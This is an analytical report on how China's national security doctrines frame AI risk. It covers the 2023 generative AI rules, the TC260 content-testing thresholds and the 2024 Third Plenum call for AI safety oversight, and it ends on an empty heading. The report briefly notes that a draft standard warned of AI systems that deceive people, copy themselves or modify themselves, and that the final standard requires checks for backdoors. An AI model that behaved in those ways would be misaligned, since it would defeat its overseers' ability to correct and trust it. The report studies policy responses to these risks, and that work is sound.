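# China's principle of coordinating development and security as a frame for AI risk

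## The two doctrines: holistic national security, and coordinating development and security

Chinese official policy treats the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, which the Chinese Communist Party organises around two linked doctrines. One is the holistic approach to national security (*zongti guojia anquan guan*, also translated as the "overall" or "comprehensive" approach), which Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set out in April 2014. It joins politics, the economy, society, technology and many other fields into one security system under Party leadership. The other is the principle of coordinating development and security (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), under which officials must plan growth and security together so that each supports the other.

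Since 2023 the Party and the government have fitted rules for chatbots, a technical framework for AI safety, emergency planning and the national economic plan into this frame. Much of the AI safety debate elsewhere starts from catastrophic outcomes, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. The Chinese doctrines took shape around other concerns, chiefly the survival of Party rule. The weight Chinese policy gives to an AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on the doctrines' general priorities and on what they leave open.

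### The 2014 speech and its ordering

Xi introduced the holistic approach on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. The Party's Central Committee had decided to create the Commission the previous November. Its duties include building a legal system for state security, resolving major security problems and drawing up strategy (Jin, 2015). Many people expected it to deal mainly with foreign threats. Shen (2014) disagreed within days of the speech, arguing in *Framing China's National Security* that political security was at the core of the new concept and that the leadership would continue to see domestic factors as its largest security challenge for decades.

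Party documents still repeat the speech's ranking of types of security. The official English text, Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), makes the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the fundamental task and economic security the foundation. It lists military, cultural and public security as means of guarantee, and says China should also promote international security. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, which the state news agency Xinhua (2025) dates to 12 May 2025, makes one change to this formula by adding technology to the means of guarantee, next to military security.

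The National Security Law of July 2015 wrote the ordering into statute. Article 3 repeats the formula nearly word for word, and Article 8 requires security work to keep in step with economic and social development. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 essay for the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, counts more than 20 specialised security statutes under the law, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. More than 110 other laws and regulations contain national security clauses.

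The holistic doctrine makes the people's security its goal and political security its fundamental task, so the two seem to compete for first place. The State Council Information Office defines political security as the security of state power and of the political system, above all the Party's ruling position and Chinese socialism, and calls it the lifeline of national security. Chen Yixin's essay goes a little further in the Chinese text, describing political security as the highest form of national security, a phrase that the English translation drops. The Office argues that everything else depends on political security, because without it China would fragment and nobody could protect the people's basic interests. It also rules out any clash between political security and the people's security, because it treats Party, people and country as an inseparable whole.

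The doctrine holds that the Party's interests and the people's interests cannot diverge, so an official who meets a case where they seem to diverge gets no guidance from it except that political security comes first. The white paper adds a working rule that officials must stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. Under that rule, officials would have to consider both the damage an AI accident does and what it might do to the Party's standing.

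Catastrophic risks also fit within this scheme. The State Council Information Office prioritizes systemic risks that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", the Party's name for restoring China to strength and prosperity, and it calls for worst-case planning. A catastrophe caused by AI would qualify, as would a financial collapse or a major war.

### From 11 fields to 20

In 2014 Xi named 11 fields of national security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. AI was not among them, but it had been added by 15 April 2024 at the latest, when the Ministry of State Security marked the doctrine's tenth anniversary with a booklet covering 20 fields. Soochow University's *Party Committee Study Reference Materials* (2024) reprint the booklet, and AI and data are its last two entries. The other fields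 added since 2014 are finance, food, overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology, and "cyber" has replaced "information".

The longer list soon appeared in teaching materials in Hong Kong. Slides from the Education Bureau sort the 20 fields into three traditional ones (political, military and homeland security) and 17 non-traditional ones, including AI. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's National Security Education Day* describes a circular suggesting that pupils pick one of the 20 fields and explain how they could help protect national security in daily life.

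In 2024 the ministry defined AI security fairly narrowly, as protecting AI systems against attack, intrusion, interference, sabotage, illegal use and accidents so that they run stably and reliably. Models, data and products should also keep properties such as confidentiality, robustness, transparency and fairness. The same booklet's definition of cybersecurity lists the same dangers in the same order, with "networks" in place of "AI systems", so the ministry seems to have extended its cybersecurity definition to AI. Under the AI definition, a system is mostly something to protect, or a tool that the wrong people might use. The definition doesn't easily cover a system that runs perfectly well while people lose the ability to correct or stop it, although "accidents" is broad enough to include it.

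Official lists of security fields do not always agree. After the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, two Party publishing houses produced a study guide on its decision, part of which is available in translation as Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. The answer to question 95 names 16 fields as examples, but not finance, food, AI or data. Two questions later, however, the guide places AI security inside the holistic approach. The list was more likely copied from an older one than written to leave AI out.

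The list of security fields is still growing, and the State Council Information Office says its scope adjusts as the country develops. Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with direct ties to the Ministry of State Security, counts ten newly designated domains for the planning period from 2026 to 2030. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, which summarises his article, lists AI among the ten, along with low-altitude security, which concerns drones and other low-flying aircraft and appears for the first time. Being on the list makes AI a recognised security matter but doesn't establish how it ranks against the other fields, except that Chen puts political security ahead of them all.

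### Coordinating development and security

The second doctrine, coordinating development and security, has a longer history than the first. Shangguan, in *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China*, traces the phrase to the 2006 white paper on national defence, where it was only part of security strategy. The problem it addresses is older, and Shangguan, writing as a Party scholar, divides that problem's history into three periods.

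Under Mao, security needs constrained development. In the 1960s the leadership judged that war was close and launched the Third Front, a programme to build up a strategic rear with its own industry. After 1978 development took priority. Deng Xiaoping judged that war could be postponed, and security, usually called "stability", became a condition for growth. Under Xi, the Party claims to unify development and security.

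The formula uniting development and security gradually moved from speeches into the Party's basic documents. In April 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. Li and Wu's *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security* records that in November of that year he told a conference on foreign affairs to coordinate the two as major tasks. The 2017 Party congress made coordinating them a major principle of governance.

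In October 2020 the Central Committee's Fifth Plenum wrote the coordination of development and security into the guiding ideology for the 14th Five-Year Plan, the national economic programme for 2021 to 2025. The plenum's recommendations gave the subject its own chapter and, according to Shangguan, asked for security in every field and at every stage of development. A year later the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, approved a National Security Strategy for the same five years. Chen Yixin presents it as an achievement that China now planned security and economic development on the same schedule. Li and Wu add that the principle entered the Party constitution in October 2022.

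The 2025 white paper devotes one of its main parts to the principle. The State Council Information Office compares development and security to the two wings of a bird and the two wheels of a cart, and it names new technologies as a critical frontier for balancing them. It argues that development provides the material and technical strength that security needs, and that a country without security cannot keep what it has built. It also warns that a development problem can become a security risk and that weak security can stifle development.

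The key word for officials is *tongchou*, translated as "coordinate", which Shangguan explains as unified planning with comprehensive consideration. In practice, this means weighing security while a project is still being planned, and the State Council Information Office also wants clear boundaries that development may not cross. According to the chronology in Soochow University's reprint, Party rules from 2018 make Party committees at every level answerable for national security in their own area, so a provincial leader cannot leave it to the police or to Beijing.

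Shangguan quotes an official statement that equally condemns ignoring potential risks for the sake of development and hesitating over development for the sake of security. Neither the statement nor the white paper specifies how to weigh development against security, such as how much growth a given reduction in risk is worth. In Shangguan's own account, the balance depends on how the leadership reads the environment, what tasks it sets, and which means it picks. The right balance can therefore change while the principle stays the same, because the leadership has come to see the world as more dangerous. Shangguan points out that the 2022 Party congress was the first since 1987 that did not describe peace and development as the themes of the times.

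### Does security now outrank growth?

Chinese writers disagree about this, politely and in a shared vocabulary. Chen Xiangyang makes the clearest case for a shift towards security. According to a summary by China Policy, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, Chen holds that the Party raised the priority of security explicitly to correct officials' long habit of putting development first. China Policy itself describes the years since 2014 as a fundamental reorientation, in which the Party has centralised its control over an ever wider range of policy in the name of security.

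Shangguan, by contrast, argues that security is relative and not the highest goal, and that development is the greatest security. Coordination, in this view, does not mean emphasizing only security and putting development second. Shangguan warns that treating too many things as security problems wastes resources, raises the cost of governing and may leave the country less able to protect itself later.

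Li and Wu argue that development and security form one organic whole, so setting them against each other is one-sided whichever is favored. They fault mainstream Western economics for treating security as an outside constraint on growth, and argue that good development includes a resilient economy with controllable risks. Their argument has some merit. A power grid that fails every summer is both insecure and badly developed, and there is no benefit in treating these as separate problems.

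The argument is weaker where the two goals conflict. Shangguan criticizes much of fellow theorists' work for assuming the unity of development and security at the outset and paying too little attention to their opposition. Development brings change, competition and risk, while security calls for stability and certainty, and in Shangguan's view one often fails to produce the other. Frontier AI is a clear candidate for such a conflict, since a faster release may bring growth and a slower one may leave time for testing. Almost any outcome also satisfies the unity thesis, because a ministry can say it coordinated the two goals whether it delays a product or rushes it out.

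The official wording does not establish whether development or security takes priority, because it ranks several goals first. In the Chinese text of the white paper, high-quality development is the "first task" and national security the "top matter". The State Council Information Office also puts each of people's lives and health, political security, and the security of the basic economic system first. Its English translation softens a line that favours development. The Chinese says that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all, while the English says only that stagnation leads to insecurity.

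Security ranks much higher than it did in the reform era, when it served mainly as a supporting condition for growth. This does not mean that security now generally takes priority over growth, and the Party avoids saying so in its texts. However, Chen Yixin, Chen Xiangyang and the State Council Information Office all place political security ahead of every other field of security, while AI safety has no comparable guarantee of priority.

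### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate safety, which is about accidents and unintended harm, from security, which is about enemies such as hackers, spies or terrorists. Chinese uses *anquan* for both. In the study guide, the heading of question 97 is about why China should establish a *rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*, which Interpret: China's translators render as "a regulatory system for AI safety". The next line repeats the Chinese phrase, and they translate it, also correctly, as "an AI security regulatory system".

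The State Council Information Office has the same difficulty and handles it differently. The English version of its passage on AI translates the single word *anquan* as "safety and security", and it does the same for nuclear matters. Elsewhere the translators choose one word or the other. In the white paper's summary of the doctrine, they use "safety" for the people and "security" for politics, although the Chinese uses one word for both.

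This matters for anyone reading Chinese AI policy in translation. An official call for AI *anquan* may concern a model that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, a foreign intelligence service that steals the model, or a chatbot that criticises the Party. It may well cover all three. The phrase alone is therefore equally weak evidence that the drafters had catastrophic risk in mind or that they were thinking only of censorship. Readers need the surrounding text to tell which dangers the drafters meant.

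### Which documents bind

Chinese AI policy appears in documents that differ greatly in authority. They are usually ranked from decisions of the Party leadership down to essays in Party journals.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Central Committee | Binds Party members and sets the direction for state bodies; courts do not apply it directly |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds companies, citizens and officials; ministries write detailed rules under it |
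| Plan | The Central Committee proposes, the government drafts and the Congress approves | Gives tasks to ministries and provinces; only some targets are compulsory |
| Standard | Standards bodies such as TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Usually voluntary, unless a law or a regulator requires it |
| Journal essay | *Qiushi* and other Party journals | Binds nobody, but shows officials what the leadership wants them to think |

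A policy document's political rank does not always match its practical effect. A Central Committee decision ranks far above a ministry's rule, but it may mention AI in only one sentence and leave the details to others, while the ministry's rule can keep a product off the market. Voluntary standards also gain force when a regulator uses them to decide which products to approve.

Xi's speeches have no fixed rank among official documents. Officials treat them as the Party line immediately, and their content gains legal or disciplinary force when it is written into a more authoritative document. The holistic approach, for example, moved from a speech in April 2014 to a statute in July 2015 and the Party constitution in October 2017. White papers and study guides explain policy but create no duties of their own, so the 2025 white paper is good evidence of what the doctrine is but poor evidence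 of what any AI company must do.

### Four tests

The doctrines can cover nearly any danger, so a mention of AI risk in an official text proves little by itself. Four questions help to distinguish a mention from a commitment, in both speeches and statutes.

The text may place loss of control over an AI system under science and technology, under public safety beside floods and factory fires, or among the systemic threats to national rejuvenation. This placement affects which officials take charge of the risk and what they look for. The order of items within a list is a weaker clue, since drafters often copy old lists.

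Whether a rule is binding depends on who issued it and which verbs it uses. A provision that says "must" and names an authority and a penalty is more binding than one that says "explore" or "promote", even in the same document.

Measurement is easier to overlook, but it matters because officials who must report a number have a reason to act on it. Without measurement, a binding duty can have no practical effect. The State Council Information Office reports 21,800 workplace safety incidents in 2024, down 11 percent in a year, and 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people. Its passage on AI safety and security describes a system of regulation and assessment but contains no figures.

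The hardest question is whether development or security takes priority when they conflict. Texts that give priority to both don't settle this, so the evidence has to come from decisions that sacrifice one for the other, such as delaying a product, exempting researchers, or keeping a growth target despite a safety concern. Chinese policy can set hard limits on development. To protect food security, the state keeps at least 1.8 billion *mu* (about 120 million hectares) of farmland, and local governments are not supposed to build factories on that land even if they would prefer to. The equivalent for AI would be a level of capability or danger at which development has to stop.

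## The 2023 generative AI rules: political content as the first risk to be regulated

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired the Central National Security Commission's first meeting since the Party congress the previous autumn. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the meeting urged officials, in a single sentence, to safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and AI. It also told them to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios, and adopted a document on a monitoring and early warning system for national security risks.

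The official summary does not specify which dangers of AI the leaders meant. A wire story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that the meeting came after American scientists and technology executives had warned publicly about the perils of AI for humankind. The summary's worst-case language would fit such a warning, but it refers to China's security situation in general. The summary mentions political security alongside AI. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) pointed out that China already spent more on police and security personnel than on its military, so the leadership took political threats seriously.

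Rules for chatbots were nearly finished by then. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had published a draft on 11 April and taken comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC approved a final version internally on 23 May, a week before the commission met. The meeting therefore did not prompt the rules, though the rules follow the same order of concerns. The CAC and six other agencies issued them on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August as China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

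### What the Interim Measures require

Article 3 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the coordination principle. It commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis and to supervising generative AI in a "tolerant and cautious" way.

Article 4 lists the duties, starting with politics. Providers and users must uphold the core socialist values, the Party's official list of national and personal virtues. They must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The same item also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Later items cover discrimination, intellectual property, personal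 rights and accuracy.

Article 17 is better evidence of priority than the order of that list, because it determines which products face a check. It covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could shape what people think or help them to organise. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Filing works much like a licence. Sun and Zeng cite a report that by 4 September 2023 eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public.

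Other articles regulate services after their launch. A provider is legally responsible as the producer of the content its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and the CAC can arrange for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

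Article 2 of the Measures also contains a large exemption for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Sun and Zeng point out that China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have no such exemption. They also cite an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that favours letting these organisations use the technology internally and supply it to one another. The exemption makes sense if the danger is that AI output will sway public opinion, since the public cannot use these systems.

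### What changed between April and July

The April draft, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was a good deal stricter. The main differences are these:

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Support for home-grown innovation and secure tools | Equal emphasis on development and security, with new articles promoting innovation |
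| Research and internal use | Names research and development in its scope, with no exemption | Exempt unless the service reaches the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
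| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove, correct and report; no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Real-name registration | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban, though providers must not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
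| Penalties where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; no subversion or separatism | Same duties, plus bans on endangering national security and harming the nation's image |

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* also links the deletion of the "true and accurate" rule to criticism of the draft. The critics had a strong case, because no developer could guarantee that everything in a training set drawn from the internet was true, let alone everything a model produced from it.

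Some of the concessions are smaller than they look. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that providers may still have to verify users' identities under other laws. The deadline for retraining a faulty model is gone, but retraining remains one of the ways to correct it. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, and violators can still face criminal liability.

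The final rules expanded the political duties overall. The drafters deleted a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and tied the list of banned content more closely to existing legal prohibitions. However, they added content that harms national security, national interests or the national image, and the final Article 4 covers people who use a service as well as companies that provide it. Sun and Zeng read this as a new duty on users to avoid creating or spreading such content.

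The narrower security assessment is the most revealing change. The drafters exempted some public services but kept the requirement for those with the potential to influence public opinion, a category they took from older internet rules. They could instead have based the requirement on a model's size, its abilities or its use in power grids and hospitals.

A smaller deletion suggests the same thing. The draft listed writing malware among the abuses for which a provider must cut off a user. The final text refers only to "illegal activities", which presumably include writing malware.

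In this first test, regulators compromised to some extent on accuracy, privacy and broad oversight for the sake of development, but not on political security. Neither version of the rules mentions a catastrophic risk, so comparing them cannot show how far regulators would have compromised on one in response to industry's objections.

### How a company passes

The Measures set no numerical limit on subversive content. SAC/TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical limits on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The European standards project SESEC says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17 of the Measures. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

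The committee lists 31 risks in five categories. It also sets minimum numbers of keywords, which companies use to filter text, and of test questions for each risk:

| Category | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, from subversion to pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | None set | 20 |
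| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | None set | 20 |

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries in total, and companies should update it weekly. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500 entries, 1,600 of them in the first category. The main test bank should have at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. Most of these size targets are recommendations that a company can miss without affecting its overall result, while the pass rates are more binding.

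Testing begins with the training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which here mainly means content in the first four categories. It must then check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 percent of them free of all 31 risks. It must also check at least a tenth of the data with keywords and software classifiers, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

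The company must test the finished model on at least 1,000 questions from the main bank. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable in each of three checks, one by human reviewers, one by keywords and one by classifiers.

Two further tests concern refusals. The model must decline at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. To pass, a company's chatbot must therefore give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than refuse them all.

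Companies may run the assessment themselves or hire someone else. They judge each provision separately, attach their evidence and submit the report when they file. The company's legal representative and the people in charge of safety and of legal compliance must sign it. A company that fails some provisions receives the result "partially met", and TC260 does not prescribe what the regulator should do then.

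A full national standard replaced this arrangement in 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025, in translation) took effect on 1 November. The AI company DeepSeek had joined the drafting group by then. The standard keeps the 31 risks and the main thresholds, and extends the test banks to images, audio, video and every language a service supports. Companies must also look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

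In other respects the standard is looser. The main text still requires a 90 percent pass rate for answers, but the risk list, keyword numbers and refusal rates are now in appendices marked "for reference". It also omits a 2024 duty to assess the supply chain for a system's chips and software. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts in its preface that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

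Although this standard is voluntary, companies have a strong reason to take its numbers seriously. It applies mainly to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the filing process those services must go through.

### A warning about long-term risks, without a test

The 2024 requirements cover risks beyond content in one place, the general provisions. There, TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It asks for caution about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and lists malware and biological and chemical weapons as misuses to watch for. People who study catastrophic outcomes worry about the same dangers, which appear here in a document that companies use to get products approved.

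The passage on long-term risks was a late addition. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published that October, does not mention such risks in its general provisions. The draft also requires companies to assess themselves against every provision.

By February the committee had added the warning to Chapter 4 and limited the assessment to Chapters 5 to 8. Under the October rule, companies would have had to record a result for the warning too. The committee may have narrowed the assessment only to tidy the document, since the early chapters are mostly definitions, but the change left the warning without a test. None of the 31 risks concerns deception by a model or self-replication, and neither has keywords, a question bank or a pass rate.

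A model must refuse "obviously extreme" questions, and a request for a nerve agent recipe would surely count as one. Bans on promoting terrorism and on other illegal content might also cover some answers about weapons. But the document does not require anyone to measure whether a model could help a determined person build such a weapon, so a company could earn the best possible result, "fully met", without having checked.

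The next version, which came within three months, omitted the warning. In the same two agencies' *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), dated 17 May, Chapter 4 became an overview of the problems that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The final standard of 2025 has neither such a chapter nor the warning.

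The drafters gave no reason for the omission. The most innocent explanation is that a national standard is supposed to contain things an assessor can check, and an assessor can't check a general instruction to be cautious about self-replication. TC260 also later addressed such dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The omission is therefore poor evidence that officials stopped worrying about these risks, but the standard companies use for filing no longer mentions them.

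### Why regulators started with content

Content was the obvious place for Chinese regulators to start. Chatbots were spreading quickly, and anyone who used them could see false or offensive answers. The CAC also had most of the tools it needed, including an algorithm filing system and 2019 rules on online content that defined 11 types of illegal and 9 types of "unhealthy" information. In 2023 nobody had a reliable method for detecting deceptive models, and developing one would have taken much longer.

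Political motives mattered too. In a pair of commentaries with Arcesati in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University describes managing risk as a top priority of Chinese policy on new technology, especially where undesirable content threatens the regime. He traces the leadership's concern about public opinion to at least 1989. On this view, businesses must carry much of the burden of managing risk as a condition of operating in China.

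Chinese legal scholars offer a less political defence. In China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024), Wang Sixin, a professor of internet law at the Communication University of China, argues that rules should stay flexible and not too detailed, because technical progress keeps revealing new problems. Wang compares AI to a knife, which is dangerous or useful depending on its holder's intentions. On this view, regulators should raise the legal and security awareness of developers, operators and users.

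The comparison works well for much of what the Measures cover, including fraud, defamation and fake news, but badly for a system that can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Its operators' good intentions offer little protection if such a system deceives them. The February 2024 warning about deception and self-replication suggests that some of the drafters already recognized this problem.

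The more serious objection is that the rules cover a model's public output and largely ignore what the model can do. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, say the Measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. According to CSET's preface to the May 2024 draft, the standard mainly prevents content the Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observes that generative AI could affect China's national security in deeper ways, and cites two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who expect it to reshape the global balance of power.

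The exemption for private use widens this gap. A laboratory can train a highly capable model, and a large company can use it throughout its own operations, without filing anything under the Measures. Keeping a model from the public reduces some dangers because fewer people can misuse it, but a thief could still copy the model, or it could cause damage on the company's own network.

Defenders of the approach can reply that regulators could reuse its procedures for other risks. Chinese developers now have to test their models, keep records, name responsible managers and answer inspectors' questions, and the authorities can suspend a service. Adding a test for dangerous capabilities to that process would be far easier than starting from nothing.

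The scoring would have to change, however. A 90 percent pass rate suits harms that are frequent and individually small, since rude or disloyal answers embarrass a company but can be fixed in the next update. A single complete answer on how to make a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

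## The 2024 Third Plenum decision and its call for AI safety oversight

A year after the chatbot rules, the Party's Central Committee used its Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July 2024, to call for broader oversight of AI safety. Third plenums come about once every five years and usually deal with economic reform. Officials take them seriously because the one in 1978 began China's market reforms. The 2024 decision was published in English as the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). It has 60 numbered items and, according to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, 300 reform measures.

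One of those measures is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The drafters did not define safety, name a danger or assign the work to a ministry. Readers have had to infer their meaning from the clause's wording and placement, and from what officials later wrote about it.

### Half a sentence in item 51

The clause is in item 51, in the decision's section on national security. The item covers "public security governance", which here means protecting the public from accidents, disasters and disease. Ordinary policing comes under item 52. Item 51 starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace safety, food and drugs, and the monitoring of biological risks. Its last sentence promises a stronger cybersecurity system and, in its second half, the new oversight of AI.

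Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, infers from this placement that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is confident that the clause isn't about what chatbots write, because the decision deals with that elsewhere.

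The point about chatbots is sound, but the inference about scale is less certain, because unsafe food and factory accidents usually hurt a few people at a time, and governments handle them with inspections and penalties. The drafters also put AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity. That would fit the Ministry of State Security's definition of AI security, published three months earlier, which mostly concerns protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. The placement is good evidence that the leadership saw AI as a danger to the public, but weaker evidence that it expected AI to harm very many people at once.

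Item 51 of the decision calls for China to "institute" a new oversight system for AI, whereas the item's other measures improve, refine or strengthen something that already exists. The Interim Measures had been in force for eleven months by then, so the drafters presumably did not think that filing chatbots with the CAC amounted to the oversight they wanted. "Institute" is also a firm word by the document's standards. In item 52, the Central Committee promises only to "explore avenues" towards a unified system for managing the population.

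Xi also singled out the AI clause when he presented the resolution to the plenum as head of the drafting group. His *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* lists the main security measures under the heading "Balancing development and security imperatives". It includes only two from item 51, emergency response and AI oversight, and omits food, drugs, biological risks and cybersecurity. Xi may have had a particular interest in AI, or preferred new measures in a speech about reform. The group received 1,911 comments on the draft and made 221 changes, but the explanation does not specify whether the AI clause was among the changes.

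The official English is a less reliable guide, because "safety" translates *anquan*, which can also mean "security". AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, notes that some earlier official translations had used "security" for AI. The translators may have wanted foreign readers to think of accidents and dangerous behaviour. "Oversight" is also a little weak, since Sheehan's more direct translation, "AI safety supervision and regulation system", suggests rules as well as monitoring.

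### The decision's other mentions of AI

AI appears four times in the decision, each time in a different section:

| Item | Section | What the Central Committee wants | Subjects nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Economic development | Better policies and governance to promote AI as a strategic industry | Aerospace, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| 28 | Opening up to the world | AI cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme | Energy, taxation, disaster mitigation |
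| 40 | Culture | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | Online public opinion, protection of minors |
| 51 | National security | A new system for overseeing AI safety | Disasters, food and drugs, cybersecurity |

Item 8 treats AI as a source of growth. The section opens by calling high-quality development the primary task, and AI is second in the item's list of eight strategic industries, straight after a promise to secure more funding for "industries of the future". The item also calls for "sound and orderly" growth in these industries, but its main message about AI is that companies need support. Item 28 presents AI only as something for China to share with its partners and does not mention risk.

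Item 40 continues the 2023 policy. It comes two items after a passage on ideological work, in which the Central Committee calls for better ways to guide public opinion and spread the core socialist values. Item 40 could use the word "improve" because the CAC already had rules, a filing system and companies used to both.

The Central Committee does not rank these four items, but they started from very different positions. The AI industry could expect money and content control had a working regulator, while AI safety had half a sentence in the decision and no ministry in charge. Giving safety its own place outside the culture section is still an advance on the Interim Measures, which treated the danger of AI largely as the danger of its output. The new placement allows for harms unrelated to what a chatbot tells the public.

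### Question 97 of the study guide

The fullest official explanation of the clause is question 97 of the study guide, which Interpret: China translated. It introduces AI security as part of the holistic approach to national security, describes oversight as a way to coordinate development and security, and then gives three reasons why China needs this oversight.

The first is the speed of AI development. The compilers say large models and generative AI have made breakthrough progress, and they warn that a technology with such wide influence may change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They expect deep effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance, and they call for regulating in advance and keeping the risks as small as possible.

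The second reason is economic. The compilers see AI as an "engine" of high-quality development, and they want the state to govern it as it develops, to avoid the old mistake of developing first and governing later. They say officials should recognise that a disruptive technology may carry risks that are hard to foresee, and should give up "extensive growth at the expense of safety". They want the state to examine each disruptive innovation for loopholes or blind spots and deal with them promptly.

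The compilers' last argument concerns China's position in the world. They write that AI is tied to the destiny of all mankind. They point to American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's 2023 AI summit, and they want China to help lead the making of global rules. They also object to "walled gardens" in AI. The Chinese phrase is "small yard, high fence", which American officials use for strict export controls on a few key technologies. Part of the case for safety oversight is therefore that it would help China in the argument over access to technology.

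The compilers do not name loss of control, human extinction, or biological or chemical weapons among the harms. Risks that are "hard to foresee" could include all of these, and a short answer in a study guide can't list everything. The omission of loss of control is still informative, because the Party had already addressed the subject. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles for international rules, and Sheehan notes that it included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The compilers summarise the initiative at some length, including its principles of putting people first, equality, mutual benefit and respect for human rights, but leave out human control.

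They repeat Xi's demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". Senior leaders have used that phrase for years, and Sheehan judges from the context that they mostly meant China's sovereign control over the technology. A country can have complete control of its AI industry, with its own chips and models, and still build a system that nobody can correct.

Sheehan describes another official commentary that went further, an opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper. It appeared within weeks and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of general-purpose large models. This is much closer to the language of people who worry about catastrophic outcomes. Its publication shows that such a reading of the clause was acceptable in the Party's main newspaper, although an opinion article carries less weight than a Central Committee decision.

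### The dispute over "growth at the expense of safety"

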